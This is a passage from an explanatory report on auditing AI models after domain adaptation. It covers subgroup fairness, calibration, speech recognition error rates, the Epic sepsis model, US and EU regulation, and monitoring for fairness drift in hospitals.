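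Real models show a similar weakness. *Calibrated?* (2026) added irrelevant identity details to medical questions. A medically tuned Llama model's accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the question mentioned that the patient was gay, by 1.1 when it included a religious detail, and by 5.6 when it included both. Calibration got worse across the models, even where accuracy changed little.

The evidence is mixed on whether medical training itself causes overconfidence. The medically tuned Llama model that did poorly on jargon was more overconfident about medical terms than its general counterpart. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medical model that reads images had an expected calibration error of 44%, against 28% for a general one, but the two were built on different base models. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found medical models better calibrated than general ones, though one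 medical model, Meditron-7B, was clearly overconfident.

### When there is no single correct answer

A referral letter can't be marked against a single correct answer, as an urgency level or an exam answer can, because two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common. The auditor can start by extracting any decision the text contains, such as whether to refer the patient, and calculating the sensitivity and specificity of those decisions. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote each text can then score the rest of it against a list of points it should include and mistakes it should avoid. At least two clinicians should score some of the same texts so that the auditor can measure how much they disagree.

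Automated graders are cheaper, but they can introduce errors. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so simple grading software marked correct answers wrong. Such errors would make adaptation look harmful when only the format of the answers had changed.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both the answers and the explanations of six models. When they added six combinations of race and sex to 150 exam questions, the models changed 20.3% of their answers. A language model then searched the explanations for stereotypes and raised 3,128 flags, but 1,932 of these were in a catch-all category and no clinician checked any of them. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because the software set the patient's age to 45 when it found no age in the question, even if the case was about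 a newborn.

| Audit step | What stays the same | What text needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the shift | Comparing patients, sites and prevalence | Comparing the language, length and style of the notes |
| Choosing subgroups | The same groups of patients | Groups of users, such as people writing in a second language |
| Comparing versions | The same cases before and after adaptation | Separately tuned prompts and repeated runs |
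| Counting errors | Sensitivity and specificity of any decision in the text | Expert scores for omissions, false statements and stereotypes |
| Checking calibration | Confidence against accuracy in each group | A measure of confidence and a rule for what counts as correct |
| Planning the sample | Enough cases in every group | Extra cases to allow for disagreement between graders |

### Moving a fairness correction between states

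The whole audit also works outside medicine when a system predicts a yes-or-no outcome. *Retiring Adult* (Ding and colleagues, 2021) turned US census surveys into prediction tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or earns more than $50,000. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) counts 255 data sets for each task, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. Because every record includes the outcome, an auditor can adapt a model with 200 labeled records from a new state and then test it on thousands more.

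Ding and colleagues applied models trained in one state to another, with and without fairness corrections, and found that accuracy and the gaps between groups changed unpredictably. One likely reason is that people with the same job and education can earn more than $50,000 in one state and less in another, so the relation between inputs and outcome changes.

Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of high earners in group A and 60% in group B when the threshold is 50% for both. The developer closes this gap in the old state by lowering group B's threshold to 40%, then uses both groups' thresholds in a new state.

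| Per 100 high earners in group B | Old state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 50% | 60 | 76 |
| Score between 40% and 50% | 20 | 14 |
| Caught with the lower threshold | 80 | 90 |

If the model still catches 80% of high earners in group A, the gap in the new state was only four points before correction. The old correction turns it into a ten-point gap the other way and probably adds false positives in group B. An auditor should therefore test the model in the new state with no correction, with the old correction, and with a correction refitted to local labels, using labels that were not part of the refitting.

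*Context matters for fairness* (2022) also uses the census data to study how moving a model between states affects fairness. Studies that adapt a model to the new state and compare each group's errors before and after are harder to find, so there is little evidence from the census tasks on how well adaptation repairs a failed correction.

### Speech recognition for new accents

Speech recognition also produces text, but here the auditor has a reference, which is a transcript of what the person said. The usual measure is the word error rate:

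word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If someone says 100 words and the system gets five wrong, leaves out three and adds four, the rate is 12%.

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned the Whisper and Seamless families of speech models on English with 26 different accents. It reports the error rate for each accent, an average that counts every accent equally, and the gap between the best and worst accents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average but left several accents with high error rates. A training method that combined several fairness goals made error rates more even across accents and lowered them for difficult accents.

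A larger speech recognition model can make fewer errors on average while widening the gap between accents. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared Whisper models of different sizes and found that, on one collection of recordings, the error rate for both men and women fell from about 13% with the medium model to 11% with the large one. But the ratio of the worst accent's error rate to the best accent's rose from 3.15 to 5.34, mainly because the large model added words that speakers with Indian accents had not said. The models differed in size rather than fine-tuning, but a public service that upgraded its software would face the same problem.

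Fine-tuning can also create new mistakes. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on regional speech from the United Kingdom for use in public services. Some of the adapted models transcribed "Courtney" as "court name" and "snowing" as "now ending", errors the original model had not made. The models may have learned to follow the sounds of the dialect so closely that they used context less.

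To find such mistakes, an auditor can run both versions on the same recordings and list the words that only the adapted one gets wrong. Recordings from one speaker tend to share the same errors, so the number of speakers with each accent matters more than the number of recordings. The auditor should also keep a separate count of errors that change the meaning, because dropping "not" from "I am not taking the tablets" raises the error rate no more than dropping "the".

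## Approving, documenting and monitoring an adapted model

After an audit shows where the adapted model improved and where it got worse, the hospital has to decide whether to use it. The hospital should agree on how large a decline in performance is acceptable before testing begins. Otherwise, the people who spent months adapting the model will find it easy to argue that a bad result in a small group can be ignored.

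### Limits set before anyone sees the results

The hospital writes down which groups it will compare, the measure and decision threshold it will use, and the largest loss it will accept in any group. It also decides what to do about groups with too few cases. Suppose it allows sensitivity to fall by at most five percentage points, and approves the model for a group only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above −5 points. Groups A and B below come from the earlier before-and-after comparison. Group C has 20 ill patients, including one whom only the original model detected and one whom only the adapted model detected.

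| Group | Ill patients | Change in sensitivity | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +3 points | 0 to +6 | Approve |
| B | 100 | −8 points | −15 to −1 | Refuse |
| C | 20 | 0 points | roughly −14 to +14 | Unresolved |

A laxer rule would reject the model only when the whole interval lies below −5. It would approve the model for all three groups, including group B, where adaptation probably did harm. Patients in small groups would then bear the risk that comes from having too few cases.

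The strict rule needs many labels. If the two versions disagree about 12% of ill patients, as in group B, and adaptation has no real effect on sensitivity, a group needs about 380 ill patients to have an 80% chance of passing. Most small groups will stay unresolved, so the hospital needs a default for them. It could keep the original model for those patients, or have a clinician check every result while it collects more cases. The hospital also needs limits on false alarms and on calibration error near the threshold, since flagging nearly everyone would keep sensitivity high.

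### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the adapted model on incoming patients and records its predictions without showing them to staff, so the predictions don't influence patient outcomes. The trial tests the model on live data, where a laboratory result may arrive hours late or a field may be empty. Running the original version alongside it lets the auditor compare both versions on the same current patients.

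The length of the trial should depend on the smallest group. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four sites, including MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. In just over a year, MetroHealth recorded sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 560 hospital visits by Black patients, 164 by Hispanic patients and 30 by Asian patients. At those rates, collecting 100 cases would take about ten weeks for Black patients, eight months for Hispanic patients and three and a half years for Asian patients.

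A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a model's predictions. Doctors might dismiss alerts more often for one group of patients, for instance, so the hospital should first use the approved model in a few wards and record what staff do. Some hospitals can't run a fully silent trial. The four sepsis sites already relied on an older model's alerts, so they switched to the new model and left the old one running silently.

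### Who can refuse, and the way back

One named person who neither built nor bought the model should have the authority to refuse approval and to switch the model off later. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) cite a recommendation from the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists that imaging departments appoint a responsible radiologist to audit their AI systems regularly. They also note concerns that few clinicians are trained to do these audits.

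A hospital can more easily refuse an adapted model if it can return to the original. It should keep the original model, its threshold and its data feed in working order, and rehearse the switch. It needs the old threshold because the original model with the new threshold would be a third version, which may never have passed a test. If there was no earlier model, the hospital would have to return to care without one. Liu and colleagues advise weighing the harm of sudden withdrawal, since staff may have come to depend on the system.

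### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues set out five steps, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. Their running example is a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

In the first step, scoping, the auditors define what the system is for and what using it should improve. The hip system looks for fractures near the top of the thigh bone, so that an orthopaedic team can admit the patient sooner. The auditors also list any outcome so serious that it should never happen.

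In the second step, mapping, they trace how data moves through the system and how the patient moves through care, and list what could go wrong at each point. They use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that scores each possible failure for its severity, its frequency and the chance that someone would notice it in time. The hip auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, where a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. They left out the score for noticing a failure in time because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures. The combined score ranks the risks, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

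Third, the auditors collect documents and data, such as a description of the training data, earlier evaluations and the model's version history. Developers rarely share the code, but auditors get most of the benefit of having it if they can run new cases through the model.

In the fourth step, testing, the auditors review the model's errors one by one, compare subgroups, and alter inputs to see which changes make it fail. In the hip audit, many of the errors came from patients with abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labelled every such hip in the data and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

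In the last step, reflection, the auditors use the findings to decide what action to take, write a report and plan the next audit. The developer can retrain the model or adjust its threshold. The hospital can add human checks, restrict the model's use or withdraw it. For the hip system, the proposal was to monitor false alarms in deformed hips and, if the problem proved real, to stop using the system for those patients. Liu and colleagues worry that such exclusions could legitimise worse care for some groups.

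The framework needs two additions for an adapted model. It examines one version of a system, so auditors have to run the original model on the same cases to learn what adaptation changed. It also leaves deciding which errors are acceptable to the last step, when everyone knows the results. Setting limits on acceptable errors during scoping would avoid this.

### What to report by subgroup

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, recommends including performance with confidence intervals, both overall and in key subgroups, and the results of any model updating. Researchers choose which subgroup measures to report.

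STANDING Together, an international consensus on health data sets, has 29 recommendations. It recommends that people who document data sets describe who is in the data, who is missing, and how attributes such as ethnicity were obtained. It recommends that people who use the data, among other things, name in advance the groups at risk of worse results in their particular setting and report how the model performs for each group. The recommendations set no limit on how much worse a group's results may be, and they are not law.

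### The rules in the United States

A manufacturer that changes an approved medical device may need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. For AI devices, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

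A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the model will be adapted to individual hospitals, the manufacturer should state that the change will differ between sites and explain how it will test the versions. A plan could, for example, allow retraining on at least 500 labelled local images and cancel the update if sensitivity falls below a stated level. The FDA's guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

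The FDA recommends test data that represent the intended patients, including by race, sex and age. This guidance is for manufacturers and creates no general duty to publish subgroup results from each hospital that receives an adapted version. A hospital that adapts its own model may never file a plan.

The 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care applies directly to hospitals that receive federal funds, but it does not prescribe a test. The rule's duty to identify decision tools does not cover an X-ray model that doesn't use race, sex or a similar attribute as an input, even if adaptation has made the model worse for one racial group. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies.

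### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under device law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone these duties. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date applies to medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so the supplier of a triage tool has to check which category the tool falls under.

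Four articles matter most for an audit.

- **Data.** The European Commission's *Article 10* text requires developers to examine their data for likely biases, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. This concerns the data sets behind the product, so it doesn't require a subgroup test at every hospital.
- **Accuracy.** Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. An overall figure could satisfy this.
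- **Instructions.** The European Commission's *Article 13* adds performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".
- **Monitoring.** The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Hospitals may supply such data, and the article does not mention subgroups. The Commission has to publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

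The amendment also allows hospitals, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, but states that this does not oblige them to check.

Adapting a model can change who has these duties. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider must then cooperate, which can include disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. A system on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether recalibration or local fine-tuning would count. The rules for medical devices may also become lighter before they apply, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection.

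### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, all with the same fixed formula. When Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021, its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

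Other evaluations also found problems, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs for the model's first version that range from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could recognise patients doctors had already started to treat.

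*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022, as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, which makes it a large-scale case of domain adaptation. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

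| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version beat it at every one. But even with local training, scores were not interchangeable between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

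The last row of the table also matters. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. If those patients counted as missed, sensitivity in Michigan would be 42%. If blood counts come later for some groups, more of their members will go without a usable prediction, although patients who arrive with sepsis arguably need treatment more than a forecast.

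The study reported how common sepsis was, the spread of scores, and the AUROC for each age, sex, racial and ethnic group. Wong and colleagues found that performance followed the sepsis rate, with no major deviations by group. That is somewhat reassuring, but none of these measures gives a group's sensitivity or false alarms at the threshold that triggers alerts. The researchers were following the TRIPOD+AI checklist, so following it does not guarantee that readers get those figures.

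Emory recorded 1,074 sepsis visits by Black patients and 629 by White patients, enough to measure a difference in sensitivity between the two groups to within about five points. Because both versions scored the same patients, the researchers could also have counted newly missed and newly caught cases in each group. MetroHealth had only 30 sepsis visits by Asian patients, so a measured sensitivity of 60% could mean a true sensitivity anywhere from 42% to 75%.

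The model may also perform worse for a clinical subgroup that the overall results hide. It did better at sites where more sepsis began before admission, and Wong and colleagues suspect that it has more trouble with sepsis that develops in hospital. They did not report separate results for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care.

All four sites had trained the model locally before the study began, so the study had no version without local training for comparison and can't show whether that training helped or harmed any group. Evidence from elsewhere was slow to appear. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models generally had lower and more variable AUROCs in practice than Epic had reported, but it found only one published external validation of the second version of any Epic model.

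### When outcomes arrive late or treatment changes them

Once the model is in use, its errors emerge slowly. A 30-day readmission takes a month to confirm, and the return of a cancer can take years. Meanwhile, the hospital can track the share of each group that the model flags, how often inputs are missing, and whether the images or records have changed. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, but steady figures don't prove that the model is still accurate. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic and whose users temporarily switched it off.

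Even when outcomes arrive, the model may have changed them. Suppose it correctly predicts a 40% risk of a complication without treatment for 100 patients in each of two groups, and treatment halves that risk. Staff treat everyone in group A but only a quarter of group B. About 20 patients in A and 35 in B then have the complication. The model appears to overestimate risk badly in A and only slightly in B, although its predictions were equally good for both groups and group B got worse care. If the hospital recalibrated the model to these outcomes, it would lower the predicted risks in group A, and staff might stop giving a treatment that was working.

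To avoid this mistake, the hospital has to record who received treatment after each prediction. The outcomes from the silent trial give a baseline that the new model didn't affect. Looking only at untreated patients is less reliable, because staff may have chosen not to treat those who looked well.

For sepsis, the distortion can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a body fluid culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would help create the diagnosis that the model predicted. Sepsis rates did not change after the sites switched models, which suggests that the effect was small overall, though opposite changes in two groups could cancel out. Patients with untreated sepsis never count as cases, so monitoring would not reveal that the model had missed them.

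### Fairness drift

A model that treated groups alike at approval may stop doing so. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift, meaning that performance changes by different amounts in different groups. Davis and colleagues looked for it in 1.7 million operations at hospitals for US military veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also tested a second set of models, which they recalibrated whenever calibration in the whole population got worse. They recalibrated twice for death, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

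| Gap between groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for readmission, women and men | Widened | Returned almost to its first size |
| Accuracy for death, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy for pneumonia, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy for pneumonia, Black and White patients | Widened | Remained |
| Calibration for pneumonia, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

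Without updates, the gap in the last row narrowed only because the predictions became less accurate for men. Updating corrected most of that loss of accuracy without making anyone worse off, so the gap remained.

Accuracy is a poor metric for detecting problems in these models. At the start, the models were more accurate for women, who had fewer complications, but sensitivity was lower for women than for men, by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model. Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy but reduced its sensitivity below the original level, much as recalibration did to the malnutrition model at Mount Sinai.

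Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. Their updates only recalibrated the predicted risks, and men accounted for 91% of the operations, so updates that adjusted for each group separately might do better. The results still show that a single fairness check at approval is not enough, and that an update can widen or narrow a gap between groups.

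### Alarm limits for small groups

Even this national data set contains only about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with at most 36 deaths among them, so a quarterly sensitivity of 80% for women has a margin of error of at least 13 points. A single hospital will have far fewer operations and deaths.

Liu and colleagues recommend hard stops, which are minimum performance levels, agreed in advance, below which a model is withdrawn immediately. In a small group, the minimum has to allow for chance variation. The table compares three alarm rules over a year for a model that normally catches 80% of the ill people in a group with ten ill members per quarter.

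| Alarm sounds if the model catches | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm if sensitivity falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer of 10 in any quarter | 40% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer of 10 in any quarter | 3% | 52% |
| 26 or fewer of 40 over the year | 2% | 79% |

Staff would soon learn to ignore the first rule's alarms. The second rule would miss a serious decline about half the time. Adding up the whole year's cases detects a decline much more reliably than the second rule, with no more false alarms, but it takes longer, and by then the model could have missed 16 of 40 ill people. A hospital can combine the approaches, using the more sensitive first rule to trigger a review of the missed cases and the yearly rule to trigger a stop. Pooling alarms across hospitals that use the same version would also help if their patients and labels are similar.

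### Repeating the audit after each update

Every update creates a new adapted model, even if it changes only two numbers in a recalibration formula. The hospital should run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and apply the same limits in each group. It needs fresh cases, because the developer may have used the earlier ones to make the update. A new scanner, a change in laboratory methods or a different rule for diagnosis also requires another audit, even if the model has not changed.

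Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If four updates in a row each lower group B's sensitivity by three percentage points, every one could pass a five-point limit while sensitivity falls from 80% to 68%. The hospital should therefore keep the first approved version and also measure the total loss against it.

Test-time adaptation makes approval harder, because the model can change with every batch of patients and there is no fixed version to approve. The hospital can limit the changes by freezing the model at set intervals and auditing each frozen copy before using it. If the model has to keep adapting between audits, staff can test a copy of the current model on a fixed set of labelled cases each day, and return to the last approved version if performance on any patient group falls below that group's minimum.
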